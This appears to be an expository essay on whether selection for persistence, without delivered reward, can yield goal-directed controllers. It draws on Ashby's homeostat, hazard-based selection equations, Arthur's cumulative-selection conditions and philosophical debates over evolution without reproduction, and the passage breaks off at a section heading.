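# Whether selection for persistence alone can produce goal-directed behaviour in controllers

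## The question and the concepts it needs

Selection for persistence occurs when some members of a population last longer than others because of what they are or do, so that the longer-lasting kinds make up a growing share of what remains. Biologists and philosophers have applied the idea to organisms, grains of rock and the planet's nutrient cycles. It also applies to controllers, which are rules or mechanisms that map sensed inputs to actions on a body or an environment. Examples include a thermostat, the chemistry that makes a bacterium change direction, and code that steers a robot.

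Suppose that the controllers in a population differ, and that those which keep their surroundings in a certain state last longer as a result. Nobody tells them which state that is or scores them. In time, most of the surviving controllers may be ones that hold the state, and an observer who arrives late will see them bring their surroundings to it and restore it after a disturbance. Is that state their goal? Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a situation of this kind with very small controllers, but the question goes back at least to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The answer depends a good deal on what "persistence", "alone" and "goal" mean, and writers on the subject do not all use these words in the same way.

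### A marble, a thermostat and a bacterium

A marble released at the rim of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an equilibrium, a state that the system does not leave unless something disturbs it. It is also an attractor, a state (or set of states) that the system moves towards from anywhere in some surrounding range. An equilibrium need not be an attractor. In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) gives the example of a ball on a corrugated surface. A ball exactly on top of a ridge would stay there, so the ridge is an equilibrium, but the slightest nudge would send the ball away, so only the troughs are attractors. The marble reaches the bottom of the bowl without sensing anything and without a controller, because of gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl.

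The thermostat does contain a controller. In the gas-heated version that Ashby describes, warmth swells a capsule, which moves a lever that turns down the gas. The flame shrinks and the water cools, which shrinks the capsule again. This circular chain of cause and effect is called feedback. Feedback alone does not keep the temperature steady. If someone fits one part the wrong way round, so that warmth turns the gas up, a small rise in temperature causes a bigger one, and so on until the solder melts. Even a working thermostat may never settle at one temperature. Many keep oscillating slightly around the chosen temperature, in which case the attractor is a cycle and not a point.

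A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random new direction. The modelling study *Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that it reaches regions with more food by changing how often it tumbles. According to *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, bacteria measure the concentration of a nutrient from one point to the next. While the measured concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble. It steers only through the timing of its tumbles, without choosing a direction. Each run also changes the next measurement, which creates feedback.

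Someone built the thermostat and chose its setting, but no one did this for the bacterium. Ashby applied the term "goal-seeking" to every stable system, including a swinging pendulum, and thought this committed him to nothing metaphysical. Many philosophers do not call a marble in a bowl goal-seeking, and have looked for what the thermostat or the bacterium has that the marble lacks.

### Survival and reward

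A horse's matter and energy still exist after it dies, so Ashby needed a definition of survival in terms that an experimenter could measure. He started from the fact that some of an animal's variables matter far more than others. A man is unharmed if his hair goes from four inches to one, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure goes from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for those, like blood pressure, that must stay within limits for the animal to live. Blood glucose is also one, with limits at roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. An animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits. The viability region is the set of all states in which every essential variable is within its limits.

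A viability region, the set of states in which something can survive, is different from an attractor, the set of states towards which a system tends. A thermostat set to 60 °C will reliably hold a fish tank at that temperature, which will kill the fish but probably not harm the thermostat, because an ordinary thermostat does not depend on the temperature it maintains. A bacterium, however, needs the food it swims towards. Selection for persistence requires this kind of dependence, in which the controller's actions change a state that affects how long the controller lasts.

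Selection also works on a different timescale from the feedback inside any one controller. Ashby uses shivering to distinguish two processes that biologists both call adaptation. Long ago, natural selection produced the shivering mechanism by turning a species that did not shiver in the cold into one that did. Today, feedback within that mechanism makes a member of the species begin to shiver when it goes out into the cold. Selection can therefore change how a population of controllers tends to behave even if no individual controller learns.

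Learning from reward is a different process. A circus bear rides a bicycle because a trainer rewarded some of its movements and punished others. Delivered reward is any score or feedback signal that reaches the controller or the rule that adjusts it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical signal, depends on delivered reward. The field's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be defined as maximising one such signal.

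Ashby gives coughing as an example of an inborn reflex. An animal that is bad at clearing its windpipe is less likely to survive, and over many generations that was enough to perfect the reflex. No trainer adjusted the cough, and neither did any signal about the animal's chances of survival. A behaviour's implicit fitness is its effect on survival and copying. Nobody computes this effect, and the controller receives no signal of it.

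*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats self-persistence, meaning survival for long enough to replicate, as the terminal goal of a biological agent, and its other goals as means to that one. This may be right, but it presupposes an answer to the question at issue. The fact that organisms persist because of how they behave does not show that they aim to persist.

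### Two meanings of persistence

In the literature on goals, "persistence" describes an entity's behaviour rather than how long it lasts. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define it as the tendency of an entity on its way to a goal to return to its course after a disturbance. A bacterium is persistent in this sense if it keeps getting back on its path to a piece of sugar after small random currents knock it off. They also warn that people who study random walks use the word for the tendency to keep moving in the same direction. By that definition, a bacterium swimming in a straight line away from its food is highly persistent.

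Persistence can also mean simply lasting. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) ask whether selection can act on the pathways by which living things recycle an essential element, taken together with the genes that drive the reactions. These pathways do not replicate as organisms do. They compete, if that is the right word, by how long they last. Daniel McShea co-wrote both this paper and the one on goal-directedness, so both meanings can appear in one researcher's work.

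"Persistence" can mean continuing to exist or getting back on course after a disturbance, and a thing can do one without the other. A grain of quartz lasts for ages but corrects nothing. A thermostat makes up for an open window within minutes, though its owner may throw it out next week. Confusing the two meanings can make this argument look better than it is: selection favours persistence, persistence is a mark of goal-directed behaviour, so selection favours goal-directed behaviour. The first premise uses the first meaning, and the second premise uses the second. From here on, "persistence" means only continuing to exist, and "recovery" means getting back on course. Whether selection for persistence tends to produce recovery is then an empirical question.

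It also matters what persists. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes a family of theories that replace reproduction with the persistence of patterns. In ordinary natural selection, the pattern is a phenotype, the observable form and behaviour of an organism, and it persists because reproduction copies the genes behind it. Copying is then just one way for a pattern to persist. A pattern can last a million years through organisms that each live for a day, so whether something has persisted depends on whether the theory is about patterns or individuals.

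### What "alone" leaves out

Suppose a shop has a thousand fish tanks, each with a randomly assembled thermostat. Ashby estimated that such a thermostat has about an even chance of being stable, so roughly half will hold a temperature and the rest will make the water steadily hotter or colder. Suppose too that boiling or freezing the tank ruins its thermostat.

With removal only, nobody replaces the ruined thermostats. The badly assembled ones go first, so the share of stable ones among those left rises, although no thermostat has improved. Selection of this kind only filters what was there at the start. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, takes a natural example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains mostly survive intact and form many beaches. Bourrat calls things that undergo only this kind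 of selection "survivors".

In the next version of the shop, a machine replaces each ruined thermostat with an exact copy of one that still works. The shop stays full, and the types that last longest can come to fill it, but the best type at the end was already there at the start. For this to count as copying, the replacement must inherit the original's construction. Bourrat uses "procreation" for the case in which new entities inherit none of their parents' properties, as would happen if the machine filled every gap with another random assembly.

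Finally, if the copying machine makes small mistakes, such as a slightly stiffer lever or a slightly larger capsule, a mistake that shortens a thermostat's life tends to disappear with that thermostat. The machine has more time to copy a mistake that makes the thermostat last longer, and later mistakes modify that improved version. Through this process, called cumulative selection, the shop may eventually contain thermostats unlike any it started with.

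People who disagree about what persistence "alone" can do may have different cases in mind. Someone thinking of the beach will correctly say that removal creates nothing new, while someone thinking of organisms has usually assumed copying and variation without saying so. Shkolnikov's simulation includes both, since a mutated copy of a living controller replaces each one that expires. "Alone" there excludes reward but not inheritance.

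### Reward, fitness and design

The claim that nobody told the controllers what to do is also ambiguous. It can mean that they received no reward, that no fitness criterion existed, or that no designer chose the state that selection favoured, and each of these needs its own evidence.

Inspecting a controller's wiring usually shows whether a reward reaches it. In the fish shop, none does. A sensor reading counts as a delivered reward only if the controller, or some rule that adjusts it, uses the reading as a score. Otherwise the reading is just an input to the controller's behaviour, even if it measures something important to the controller's survival, as the bacterium's sugar reading does.

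The claim that no fitness criterion exists is far stronger, and it is false for the fish shop. The thermostats last for different lengths of time because of how they were built, so anyone could rank them by expected lifetime. The owner could remove this ranking only by ignoring the temperatures and destroying thermostats at random, and then nothing would favour the stable ones. So if there were literally no fitness criterion, there would be no selection either. Shkolnikov does not make this claim, and grants that differential persistence "supplies a fitness criterion" at the level of the population.

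Whether the favoured state was designed depends on who, if anyone, linked it to survival. If heat just happens to ruin thermostats, perhaps nobody chose anything. But if the owner fits every tank with a fuse that destroys the thermostat when the temperature leaves the range 24 to 26 °C, the owner has chosen the favoured state without sending any thermostat a signal. Shkolnikov did something similar by giving each controller an internal clock that runs down twenty times more slowly near food. No one arranged such a link for the bacterium. A designer who chooses which state prolongs a controller's life has made a substantial choice, but may still leave open how controllers reach that state.

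Three questions follow. Can selection for persistence, with no delivered reward, produce controllers that hold a state, and does it need copying and variation to do so? If it can, does the process count as optimisation, given that a fitness criterion exists whether or not anybody computes it? And is the held state a goal of the controllers, as reaching the sugar seems to be for the bacterium, or only where they end up, like the marble at the bottom of the bowl?

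## How unequal persistence becomes selection, and when it accumulates

In the fish shop, the share of stable thermostats rises whether or not a machine replaces lost thermostats with copies of survivors. If the population is large, the share of each type changes at the same speed in both cases.

### How the longer-lasting types take over

A type's hazard is the rate at which its members expire. Members with a hazard of 1 per day last one day on average, and those with a hazard of 0.05 per day last twenty. The algebra assumes that a member's hazard does not change with age, which is true of radioactive atoms and at best roughly true of thermostats.

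Let type i have Nᵢ members, a hazard of hᵢ and a share pᵢ of the population. With removal only, the type loses hᵢNᵢ members a day. The whole population of N members loses h̄N a day, where h̄ is the mean hazard of all current members. So the type shrinks by a fraction hᵢ a day while the population shrinks by a fraction h̄, and the difference drives the type's share:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(h̄ − hᵢ)

When the machine fills the gaps, type i still loses hᵢNᵢ members a day. Across the shop, h̄N gaps open each day, and because the machine copies survivors at random, new members of type i fill a fraction pᵢ of the gaps. Dividing the gains and losses by N, which is now constant, gives the same equation as before. Whether or not the machine fills the gaps, a type's share grows as long as its hazard is below the current average.

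Multiplying both sides by hᵢ and adding up over all the types shows what happens to that average:

dh̄/dt = −Var(h)

The mean hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance in hazard among the current members, and stops falling once they all have the same hazard. Whether this fall counts as optimisation is debatable.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the members are durable, with a hazard of 0.05, and the rest are fragile, with a hazard of 1. (The two hazards differ by the same factor as in Shkolnikov's simulation.) The ratio of durable to fragile members starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of about 2.6 every day. Durable members make up about 54 per cent of the population after 5 days and 99 per cent after 10, while the mean hazard falls from 0.99 to 0.49 and then to 0.06. The mean hazard falls slowly at first, because nearly all the members are fragile and so the variance in hazard is tiny.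 It falls fastest when the two types are equally common.

Asselah, Ferrari and Groisman (2009), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and Fleming-Viot processes in finite spaces*, proved a more general result, which also covers members that change type during their lives. In their model, N particles move at random among a finite number of states. Whenever a particle is about to enter a state representing death, it jumps to the position of another particle chosen at random. As N grows, the distribution of the particles approaches that of a single particle with no others to copy, given that it has survived so far. So a large population that copies its survivors has nearly the same make-up as the survivors of an enormous stock that copies nothing.

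Chance also matters in a small population. If a shop that copies survivors has 99 fragile thermostats and a single durable one, the durable type has about a 5 per cent chance of dying out before it takes over. One lineage can also take over by chance when every lineage has the same hazard. Doolittle (2016), in *Making the most of clade selection*, notes that without selection, all members of a population of constant size N will descend from a single ancestor after about 2N generations on average. So a takeover by one lineage does not show that its members were better at lasting.

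### What copying and mutation add

If copying leaves the shares unchanged, it must contribute something else. The table shows the expected number of durable thermostats in a shop that starts with a million thermostats, 10,000 of them durable. The middle column shows Bourrat's "procreation", in which 1 in 100 new assemblies is durable.

| Day | Removal only | Gaps filled with random assemblies | Gaps filled with copies of survivors |
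|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 of 1,000,000 (1%) | 10,000 of 1,000,000 (1%) | 10,000 of 1,000,000 (1%) |
| 5 | 7,800 of 14,500 (54%) | 51,000 of 1,000,000 (5%) | 539,000 of 1,000,000 (54%) |
| 10 | 6,070 of 6,110 (99%) | 81,000 of 1,000,000 (8%) | 993,000 of 1,000,000 (99%) |

With removal only, the durable type makes up a growing share of the population while losing almost 40 per cent of its members. With copying, it becomes about a hundred times as numerous as it was at the start. If each durable thermostat has a one-in-a-million chance of a further improvement, the 6,070 survivors in the left-hand column have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including an improved one, and the 993,000 in the right-hand column have about a 63 per cent chance.

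Random replacement keeps the shop full but raises the durable type's share much less. In the long run, each type's share is proportional to how often the machine assembles it times how long it lasts. Durable thermostats last twenty times as long, but the machine makes 99 fragile ones for every durable one, so the durable share levels off at about 17 per cent. If durable thermostats never expired, they would eventually fill every place in the shop without any copying. Ashby thought a single machine could become stable in roughly this way, by changing at random until it no longer had to.

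Mutation adds new types. If the machine makes mistakes, the equation for the mean hazard gains a second term:

dh̄/dt = −Var(h) + h̄Δ

Here Δ is the average amount by which a copy's hazard exceeds that of its original. Most random changes to a working thermostat make it worse, so Δ is normally positive and mutation raises the mean hazard. But a few copying mistakes produce thermostats with a lower hazard than any the shop has had before, and selection then spreads those.

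Because of the h̄ in the second term, fewer new variants appear as the thermostats come to last longer. A copying mistake can happen only when the machine replaces an expired thermostat, and in the example the machine makes about 990,000 copies a day at the start but only 57,000 a day by day 10. The slowdown is smaller if members can also change while they are alive, as they do in the Fleming–Viot models that *Condensation in Fleming–Viot particle systems with fast selection mechanism* (2024) describes. In those models, members move independently through a space of states, and selection occurs through killing and duplication. In Shkolnikov's simulation, by contrast, variation enters with the copies that replace expired controllers.

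### The limits of a sieve

If no new variants arise, the mean hazard cannot fall below that of the most durable member of the original population. On Van Valen's beach, for example, a grain of quartz is no tougher than it was inside the granite.

Repeating the process does not make selection cumulative. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur uses an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, who imagined pouring beads of different sizes into a cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes. The last mesh alone would have let through the same beads, even though the beads that reach the bottom seem to be the product of a long series of improvements. Arthur concludes that the granite is literally such a sieve.

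The best member of a stock is likely to be better if the stock is larger or good members are more common. Arthur works this out with a puzzle that the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. The phrase stands for something complex and unlikely, such as an eye, though neither author thinks that evolution has such a target. The puzzle is how long random changes would take to produce the phrase.

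Arthur compares three ways of searching for a phrase using L wheels with b letters each. A random search spins every wheel on every try, so all the letters must be correct at once. In the two cumulative searches, a wheel stays fixed once it shows the correct letter. In the ordered version, the letters must become correct from left to right, as when each improvement is useful only if the previous one is already in place. In the unordered version, they can become correct in any order. In both cumulative searches, each wrong wheel spins with probability µ on each try, so it becomes correct with probability p = µ/b.

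| Search | Expected number of tries | With L = 23, b = 26, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | b^L | about 3.5 × 10³² |
| Cumulative, ordered | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 |
| Cumulative, unordered | about (ln L + γ)/p | about 97 |

At one try per second, the random search would take about 10²⁵ years, the ordered search just under ten minutes, and the unordered search about a minute and a half.

In the ordered search, each wheel takes 1/p tries on average to come right, which is 26 here, so 23 wheels in a row would take 598. However, the next wheel also spins on the try that fixes a letter and may come right then too, which lowers the total by one try for each of the 22 letters after the first. In the unordered search, every wrong wheel has a chance on every try, so when d wheels are still wrong, the next success takes about 1/(dp) tries. Adding this up from d = 23 down to d = 1 gives approximately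 (ln L + γ)/p, where γ is about 0.577. The approximation ignores the chance that two wheels come right on the same try, but this makes little difference here.

A larger stock helps a random search very little. If N locks spin in parallel, the expected time falls by a factor of N, but each extra wheel multiplies it by 26. Arthur calculates that a billion tries are enough to find a phrase of about 6 letters, and that a billion searchers making a billion tries each could expect to find one of about 12. He uses the same arithmetic against the suggestion that Earth regulates its climate by luck, and that with so many planets, at least one was bound to do so. Even a trillion planets would make little difference when the number of tries needed grows exponentially.

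A sieve may still be enough to produce a simple result. If each random thermostat has an even chance of being stable, as Ashby estimates, a shop that starts with 20 will almost certainly contain a stable one, and removing the unstable ones will make it stand out. Arthur counts an adaptation as complex only if a random search would take unreasonably long to find it, which depends on the starting point. Making a limb slightly longer is not complex in this sense, but growing two limbs from none is. So before crediting selection with building a population of state-holding controllers, researchers should check how many random controllers already hold the state.

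### When improvements accumulate

Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection: an entity has features that vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation stays below an "error threshold", above which the entity loses its improvements too quickly to build on them. He considers these conditions necessary and sufficient, provided the entity does not go extinct.

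The lock shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that a wheel already showing the right letter also spins with probability ν on each try. The phrase can't be reached in a reasonable time in the unordered search if ν is greater than µ/((b − 1)(L − 1)), which is 1 in 550 for Dawkins's lock. If right wheels spun on 1 try in 10, each wheel would be right about 29 per cent of the time in the long run, and all 23 would be right together on about 3 tries in ten trillion. The threshold falls as L grows, so a more complex result needs more reliable retention.

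The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Arthur treats these as a special case of his own conditions. For finches, the entity is the population, and its state is the list of every bird's beak size. If small beaks help, a mostly small-beaked population is a longer-lasting state than an even mixture. Chicks' resemblance to their parents keeps variation below the threshold. Without it, the population would keep moving from one state to another.

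Arthur's conditions do not require copying or more than one entity, so one burglar with one lock can meet them. Whether this carries over to controllers depends on what happens when a controller fails. On the lock, a wheel in the right position stays there while the others keep spinning. But when a badly assembled thermostat boils its tank, the whole thermostat is ruined, including any good parts. A lone thermostat therefore cannot accumulate improvements unless it survives its failures and changes only the faulty parts, or at least leaves some parts unchanged. Copying removes this limit because a thermostat's good parts can survive in its copies.

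Even with copying, improvements accumulate only if the intermediate steps lower the hazard. If a thermostat with 22 of 23 parts right boiled its tank as quickly as one with none right, copying would be useless until chance had produced all 23 at once. Copying, mutation and unequal hazards therefore do not guarantee a path to any particular kind of controller. The environment must also link survival to behaviour in such a way that partly successful controllers last longer than unsuccessful ones.

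A process can also meet Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection whether or not it involves delivered reward. One of his examples is training a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the network's parameters in the direction that most reduces a measured error. He argues that this counts as cumulative selection because the nudges are smaller near the optimum, so parameter values there last longer. But the error is a delivered reward, because the rule that adjusts the network uses it as a score. Arthur remarks that the trouble with his conditions may be that too many processes fit them.

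### Whether accumulation needs reproduction

Many philosophers of biology doubt that selection among things that do not reproduce can achieve much. Neto and Doolittle (2022), in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, attribute the main objection to Samir Okasha and Peter Godfrey-Smith: without reproduction, or something like it, nothing replaces lost members. The population can only shrink, and it will probably disappear before an adaptation that takes many steps can build up.

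*Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) describes Godfrey-Smith's distinction between explaining how a trait spread and explaining how it arose. Removal can explain why most grains on a beach are quartz, but not where the quartz came from. The two explanations are connected because once a trait is common, further mutations have more places to occur. This is the difference between the 6,070 durable thermostats and the 993,000.

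The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard replies with the example of the quaking aspen. An aspen can send out runners that come up as new trunks, so what looks like a forest is a single organism thousands of years old. Bouchard argues that it evolves by persisting and growing, without reproducing. Papale thinks the example still involves reproduction, because the aspen's trunks reproduce even though the aspen as a whole does not. Old trunks die, and others send up new ones that may inherit their distinctive traits. If nothing inside the aspen were replaced, it would simply age.

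Arthur also uses the example of Pando, a 40-hectare aspen grove, which he describes as one entity whose shape and density change over time. New trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, so a patch of good soil that already has trees tends to get more. If new trunks could appear anywhere in the grove, good patches would fill up only by luck and nothing would accumulate. Papale's point applies here too, because the trunks supply the continuity. Arthur could accept this, since he thinks descriptions in terms of the parts and of the whole can both be correct.

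Doolittle defends persistence differently, using clades. A clade, such as the mammals, is an ancestral species and all its descendants. It cannot reproduce, because any species that descends from it is by definition part of it. It can only grow, shrink or die out. Doolittle argues that one purpose of reproduction is replenishment. When bacteria evolve resistance to increasing doses of an antibiotic, the drug kills the sensitive ones, so the resistant ones do not need to outcompete them. But the resistant ones do have to multiply before one of them is likely to have a mutation that lets it survive the next dose. Doolittle argues that a clade can also replenish itself by growing, as its species split into more species.

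Neto and Doolittle develop the idea with an imaginary chemostat holding a billion *E. coli*. A chemostat is a vessel that receives fresh nutrients while an outflow carries away cells at the same rate. They define a subclone as any cell and all its descendants. Like a clade, a subclone can grow or vanish but cannot reproduce. At the start there are a billion subclones, one for each cell. The outflow eliminates subclones one after another until every cell belongs to the same one.

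A mutation that makes cells divide faster gives their subclone a better chance of being the last one left, but other mutations might do so too. If the cells of one subclone cling to the wall more readily, the outflow carries fewer of them away, and the subclone may outlast others even if its cells divide more slowly. There is some evidence of similar differences in persistence between clades. Neto and Doolittle cite the palaeontologist David Jablonski, who surveyed bivalves and gastropods from the Late Cretaceous and found that mass extinctions favoured clades whose species had broad geographical ranges.

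The chemostat is a good argument that selection can act on things that do not themselves reproduce, but it does not show that selection can work without any reproduction, because no subclone would last if its cells did not divide. Neto and Doolittle acknowledge this. They call reproduction and persistence two sides of one coin, and they argue that persistence at the higher level deserves its own explanation.

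Papale goes further by proposing to replace reproduction with two properties of the whole population. The first, "memory", is a correlation between the mix of types at one time and the mix at an earlier time. The second, "regeneration", is the population's ability to maintain or increase its numbers through any process that makes new members. Variation in fitness plus memory is enough for what he calls minimal natural selection, which changes the shares of existing types. Adding regeneration gives the paradigmatic kind, which can also produce new adaptations. New members don't need a parent in either case.

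He discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau. A researcher synthesises bacteria that cannot reproduce and exposes them to a poison. She counts the survivors of each variant, records the numbers in a spreadsheet and synthesises a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant variant dominates, although no bacterium descended from another.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reject this example. They argue that the later bacteria did not evolve from the earlier ones, because the synthesis breaks the biological link between them. They also object that the researcher does nearly all the work. If people under the water controlled a woman's every movement, no one would call her a good swimmer, and in their view these bacteria deserve no more credit for their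 adaptation.

Papale's favourite real-world example is the holobiont, a host organism together with all its microbes. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, each new generation draws its hosts from one pool and its microbes from another, so a new holobiont has no identifiable parent. Zhang and Li agree that such a population regenerates without lineages, but they deny that these holobionts are proper units of selection. A mutation that kills the host would set the microbes back only temporarily, because they can live outside a host or move to another. Complex adaptations of the whole holobiont are unlikely to build up when one partner can die without lasting harm to the others and the same partners rarely stay together for long.

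Zhang and Li also think that Papale's definition of memory excludes obvious cases of natural selection. Suppose half of a population is black and half white, and each black individual has three offspring while each white one has one. The next generation will be 75 per cent black. This is clearly natural selection, but the two generations differ a good deal, so memory is weak on Papale's definition. The definition has the same problem with the thermostats, because memory would be weakest on the days when selection changes the population fastest. The objection seems right about the definition's wording but weaker against the idea behind it, since one could define memory as keeping the mix that selection leaves until selection acts again.

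On the broader dispute, the hazard equation gives some support to Papale. It requires only that a fraction pᵢ of the gaps go to type i, which can be achieved by copying individual survivors or by allocating the gaps with a spreadsheet. If the researcher's synthesis occasionally went slightly wrong, and she added to her list any new variant that survived, improvements could accumulate without parents. Zhang and Li have a point about what should count as biological evolution, which is their main concern. They found no convincing natural case without lineages, and they say that those who want to change the theory must show that such cases exist. They leave cultural evolution aside, and their paper doesn't rule out an artificial process with the same mathematics.

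Shkolnikov's controllers would be hard to classify by Zhang and Li's standards. Each new controller has a parent and takes over the body of the controller that expired, but the simulation does the copying. The experiment can therefore show what happens to controllers when something else copies the survivors, but not how controllers might come to reproduce on their own.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, take a position between the two camps. They think persistence can explain patterns in systems that do not form clear lineages, such as tumours and communities of microbes, but they do not consider it a new evolutionary process. When persistence is combined with growth or reproduction at some level, improvements can accumulate. Otherwise, they expect the changes to be more transient. A system that keeps reassembling itself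 can still improve somewhat, because its longer-lasting arrangements remain while others fall apart. The thermostats in the middle column of the table improve in this way and level off at 17 per cent.

Selection for persistence "alone" can therefore mean selection without delivered reward and, in principle, without parents. If it also means selection without any way to retain what has worked while new variation arises, it is just a sieve or a random search. Either can produce a population of state-holding controllers only if such controllers are reasonably common among random ones.

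## A single system that keeps changing until it is stable

A lone thermostat in the fish shop loses its good parts when it fails. A single machine can avoid this if something changes its settings before a failure does lasting damage. Ashby completed such a machine, the homeostat, in 1948, and used it in *Design for a Brain* to explain how animals learn behaviour that keeps them alive. Selection acts on the homeostat's settings rather than on a population of machines, in the sense that a bad setting lasts a few seconds and a good one may last indefinitely.

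### How the homeostat works

The homeostat has four identical units. Each has a pivoted magnet and sends out a current proportional to how far the magnet has turned from its central position. The currents flow through coils in all the units and push on their magnets. So when one magnet moves, it changes the currents, which move the other magnets and change the currents again.

How the magnets move next depends on the strength and direction of each connection. The direction determines which way a current pushes the receiving magnet. With some combinations, all four magnets move to the centre and return there if someone pushes them aside. With others, a small deviation causes a larger one, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

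The magnet positions serve as the essential variables, with limits about 45° from the centre. When a magnet passes its limit, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps to its next position, which gives that unit's connections new values. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switch keeps stepping every two or three seconds until the magnet is back within its limit. The delay gives a good setting time to bring the magnet back.

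Ashby called this property "ultrastability". In one test, he reversed a connection by hand so that a single unit became unstable. The magnet kept moving away from the centre, the switch stepped, and the first new value happened to make the unit stable. When he reversed the connection again, three values failed before the fourth succeeded. In a test with two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second, and the switch came to rest at a value that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled out his reversal. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, something he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable and then settled on values that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable again.

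An ordinary automatic pilot cannot change its own connections. If someone connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will keep rolling the aeroplane further over. Ashby points out that a homeostat would do the same only until the roll passed a limit, and would then change its connections until one set levelled the aeroplane.

The homeostat is not a pure case of selection without delivered reward, because its relay uses the magnet's position as a pass-or-fail score and the switch changes the settings when the position fails. But the relay is not essential. Ashby counts a part breaking as the same kind of sudden change as a step of the switch. A machine whose connections snapped under strain and re-formed at random would also keep changing until it was stable, without any device to test for stability.

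Ashby thought that animals adapt in this way. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When the biologist Herbert Jennings showered it with grains of carmine, it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water that carried the grains, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. This behaviour only loosely resembles the homeostat's, because *Stentor* usually went through its reactions in the same order, while the homeostat's values come from a random table. Ashby also admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of anything like the switches in living organisms.

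### Which settings last

A setting lasts if it never takes the machine past a limit, even if it does nothing impressive. Ashby speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek bright light, and Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a robot built to this plan. It has four photocells and two homeostat units, each driving a motor. Every three seconds it checks its essential variables, and it changes its connections at random if the light is too dim or a motor has run to its limit. A setting that lasts a minute counts as stable.

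Many of the stable settings the robot found made it spin on the spot, which keeps the light constant. Battle calls these solutions degenerate and is more interested in one that drove the robot backwards around the lamp, completing an orbit about every 6.7 seconds. Spinning passes the test of lasting a minute just as well. The designer also protected the robot from the worst results of a bad setting with a separate routine that brought it back if it strayed too far from the lamp.

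Ashby argued that small random knocks destroy some settings sooner than others. If a setting holds a magnet near its limit, a slight knock is enough to trigger a change of setting, but a setting that holds the magnet near the centre will survive the same knock. If a setting corrects nothing, repeated knocks will eventually carry the magnet to the limit. Selection for persistence can therefore produce recovery, because settings that undo knocks last longer when knocks occur.

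But the settings that last are those that keep the system within the limits at which its switches step, and those limits need not be the limits of survival. If the two do not correspond, Ashby says, the system "may seek an inappropriate goal". Animals usually spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they have no such defence against a tasteless poison. He also describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and whose mother sometimes found her leaning against a hot stove. Even well-placed limits are useless against a danger that kills at the first encounter. Ultrastability therefore depends on something else to set the limits where they give a useful warning, which Ashby attributes to the genes in animals.

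### How long the search takes

The homeostat's units all affect one another, so a good value in one unit may be useless until the others also have suitable values. The search therefore gets much harder as the system grows. Battle found in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* that adding units to a simulated robot increased the search time. In an example Ashby gives, each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and the system takes one second on average to find a stable one. Finding a setting that is stable in three such environments would take about a minute and a half, and finding one that is stable in twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

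He also imagines a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second, and compares three arrangements. His published figures for two of them do not follow from his assumptions:

| How the variables become stable | Time on his assumptions | Figure he gives |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | the same |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes | about 8 minutes |
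| Independently | about 11 seconds | about half a second |

Both errors would result from multiplying by a half instead of dividing by it. In the last row, even the correct division gives only 2 seconds, the average wait for a single variable. The slowest of a thousand takes longer, because about half of the remaining variables succeed each second and getting from a thousand to one takes ten halvings. Ashby makes a similar slip when he imagines watching passing cars for number plates that end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. He correctly says that the wait is about ten billion cars if the ten must pass consecutively, but if other cars may come in between, it is about 100 cars, not his 50. These errors don't affect his conclusion, because the first arrangement takes far longer than the other two.

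These correspond to the random, ordered and unordered searches of Arthur's combination lock, and the fully connected homeostat can only use the random one. After adapting to a second environment, it has usually lost its adaptation to the first and has to start again if the first returns. In a system divided into independent parts, each part that succeeds stays as it is while the rest go on changing. Ashby cites an experiment in which a sea anemone, fed from one side of its mouth, learned within about ten trials to reject filter paper soaked in meat juice. The other side of its mouth still accepted the paper and had to learn separately.

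Dividing the system into completely separate parts would not work either, because an animal has to coordinate its parts. Ashby eventually proposed a system whose parts become temporarily independent of one another. Random change can then build up a complicated result, but only if the problem has parts that the system can solve more or less separately.

### The argument from equilibrium

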